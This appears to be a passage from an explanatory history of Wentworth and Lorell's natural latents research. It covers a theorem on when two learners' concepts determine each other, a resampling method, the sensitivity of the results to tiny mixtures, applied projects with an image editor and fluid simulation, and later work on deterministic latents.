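In the coin example, suppose Alice's latent is the bias and Bob's is a complete record of the first batch. Bob's latent mediates trivially, since it contains everything in X₁. By the theorem, his record determines her latent to within 2 × 0.083, or about 0.17 bits. The true figure is 0.083 bits, half the bound.

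In the paper's version, the coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. The redundant latent is the median of the first batch, which is whichever side came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

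If both learners use natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent approximately determines the other. The redundancy condition is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, whatever valid latent he chooses. Bob could always choose X₁ or X₂, so each of those must determine her latent, which is what the redundancy condition requires.

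### What the theorem adds to the case for convergence

This theorem is the closest the programme has come to proving the convergence claim, because it relates the concepts of two learners without assuming anything about how either is built. It applies equally to people, neural networks and unfamiliar kinds of machine.

The assumptions are strong, though. Alice and Bob must agree exactly on the probability of every combination of observations and on how to divide those observations into parts. Bob's latents must also explain all the dependence between the parts. Real learners with different eyes, training data and computing power won't satisfy these conditions exactly.

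The theorem also concerns only information, not its format. Bob's record of 100 flips contains the bias only in the sense that somebody could work it out. A reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* gave the example of a learner with plenty of computing power that replaces the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of tree types. The catalogue still determines whether something is a tree, which is enough for communication. But a researcher who looked inside the learner for a variable meaning "tree" might not find one, which would count as a negative result in the tests on trained models.

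Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect learners to represent natural latents directly. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that must predict through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest piece of information that every part contains, which makes it useful to a system with missing or unreliable inputs. They present this as intuition. It resembles the bottleneck calculation for the linear network, in which the training objective affected whether the predictor kept the most informative channel.

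The new mathematics didn't settle the exponential form either. *Natural Latents: The Math* lists a version of it as a conjecture. The obvious proof uses a standard theorem that requires every state to have nonzero probability, but exact natural latents depend on some states being impossible. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ could occur, an exact natural latent would exist only when the two were independent.

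### Calculating a latent nobody has guessed

In the coin example, the bias was an obvious candidate for the latent, but a program searching an unfamiliar simulation has no obvious candidate. In June 2024, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gave a method that can, in principle, construct a latent without one. It redraws all the variables once, simultaneously, each from its distribution given the original values of the others. Together, the resampled variables form a latent that is competitively optimal, meaning its errors are at most a limited amount worse than those of the best available latent.

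A single simultaneous redraw avoids the problem of infinite limits and keeps most of the information. To redraw a batch of coin flips, the program in effect infers the bias from the other batch and then flips a coin with that bias 100 times. It uses the wrong bias about 3.3 per cent of the time. If it kept redrawing the two batches in turn, as in the 2022 procedure, these mistakes would accumulate, and after 100 redraws the chance of having the right bias would be 50.06 per cent.

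This still isn't a practical algorithm for a large simulation. Redrawing one variable in a Bayes net takes little computation because it depends only on the variable's Markov blanket. But good error bounds require large chunks, and drawing one large chunk given another again requires the integrals that Wentworth had been trying to avoid since 2021. The output is also as big as the original system. It contains the latent, but somebody still has to extract a short description of it.

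### When predictions almost agree

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), published the day after the resampling post, showed that the guarantee can fail badly when two learners' predictions are only approximately the same.

For example, suppose Alice expects two unrelated random strings, each a billion bits long. Bob expects the same, except that he allows a one-in-a-million chance that the second string is a copy of the first. If the strings are unrelated, an observer would need to see roughly a million pairs to get much evidence about whether Alice or Bob is right.

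Alice needs no latent, because her strings are already independent. Bob needs one that is "no copy" in the usual case and the whole string in the rare case. His latent meets both conditions almost perfectly. Someone who sees one string is nearly certain that there is no copy, with about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty left. But the latent's entropy is about 1,000 bits, which is the string's billion bits multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of a copy, and Alice's model determines none of those bits.

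One commenter doubted that this kind of sensitivity is a defect, because a short report of a decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a whole field, even though it contains very little information compared with what they know about it. This is a fair defence of concepts that change with the evidence, but it doesn't help two learners who are trying to communicate now and can't rule out a small disagreement of this kind.

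In August 2024, Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy: if a latent stays natural when the weights of a mixture change, it is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The weakness in the main theorem remained. In a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, one of the two conceded that they still had no robustness to approximate agreement, although a version of natural latents based on computer programs partly avoided the problem.

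### From theory to an image editor

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023) places natural latents in one half of a larger scheme, where they are meant to identify which structures in an environment make good concepts. The other half would explain which structures inside a trained system are natural units of representation. Wentworth hoped that a "grand theorem" would eventually connect the two halves.

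Before any such theorem existed, he and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 working on an image editor, according to *The Plan − 2024 Update*. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image-generating network. If those latents matched human concepts, users should have been able to change recognisable things in a picture directly, and their reactions would have shown how well the theory worked.

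They chose the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping either to get lucky or to learn from the failure. The editor didn't work very well, and they learned little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". When a project takes many shortcuts at once, a bad result could come from any of them or from the theory.

They then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate fluids at several scales usually choose by hand which averages to pass from the fine scale to the coarse one. A program that found natural latents could automate that choice, and a better simulator would be a product whose success is easy to measure. By the end of 2024, the work had produced nothing notable, and the pair had started another project with an image generator.

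A simulated fluid seems the better test. Its equations are known, physicists already have good summaries to compare with, and the theory can be applied to the data directly, without a learned network. It is also very similar to the chaotic simulations that stopped the original project in 2021.

Wentworth preferred image networks to language models because he wanted data close to the physical world. Words are already human abstractions, so patterns among them reveal less about where such abstractions come from. Commenters disagreed, and one argued that pixels are a messy projection of a three-dimensional scene, while text is cleaner and richer in meaning. By then Wentworth had largely given up hope that alignment research as a whole would soon mature, and expected that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

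### Random and deterministic latents

Most of the theoretical work in 2025 concerned a problem with the 2023 definition, which allowed a natural latent to contain irrelevant noise. For 1,000 flips of a coin, the bias qualifies as a natural latent, and so does the bias together with the amount of rain in Honolulu on some future day. Two such latents give the same information about the flips but don't determine each other.

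An addendum from June 2024 showed that the problem disappears if the observations nearly determine both latents. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for an answer to whether researchers could consider only such deterministic latents without losing anything. In August they announced a theorem that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a noisy one does.

In the discussion that followed, it emerged that the theorem needed repair. One participant spent much of a week looking for counterexamples, partly by hand, comparing the best noisy latent with the best deterministic one for each distribution over two variables. The deterministic latent's error was never more than twice the noisy one's, and the participant expected that the theorem could be rescued. These numerical results are encouraging, but they cover only small cases and don't prove the theorem.

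The paper reflects the move to deterministic latents. A version dated March 2025 is about when one agent can faithfully express its latents in terms of another's. The September version is about when one agent's latents are a function of the other's, which is a stricter and simpler relation. Its main theorem assumes the deterministic form of redundancy, so the gap in the August result doesn't affect whether it holds. But the gap does matter for how widely the theorem applies, because without the August result some systems might have only noisy natural latents.

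A commenter pointed out that the concept "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, because no single atom in a dog shows whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Wentworth agreed that requiring every part to determine the latent is too strict for most everyday concepts. Requiring only that the remaining parts still determine the latent when any one part is removed is too lenient, since people would still recognise a dog with many atoms missing.

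He suggested a condition in between, such as being able to recognise the dog from most random samples of 2 per cent of its atoms. The simplest version fails because a message can be scrambled across many variables so that any 2 per cent of them reveal it and any smaller set reveals nothing. Each variable in such a code would need to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting how much each can hold might save the idea. Wentworth and Lorell were still working on this and hoped to use natural latents as building blocks for structures closer to the concepts people use.
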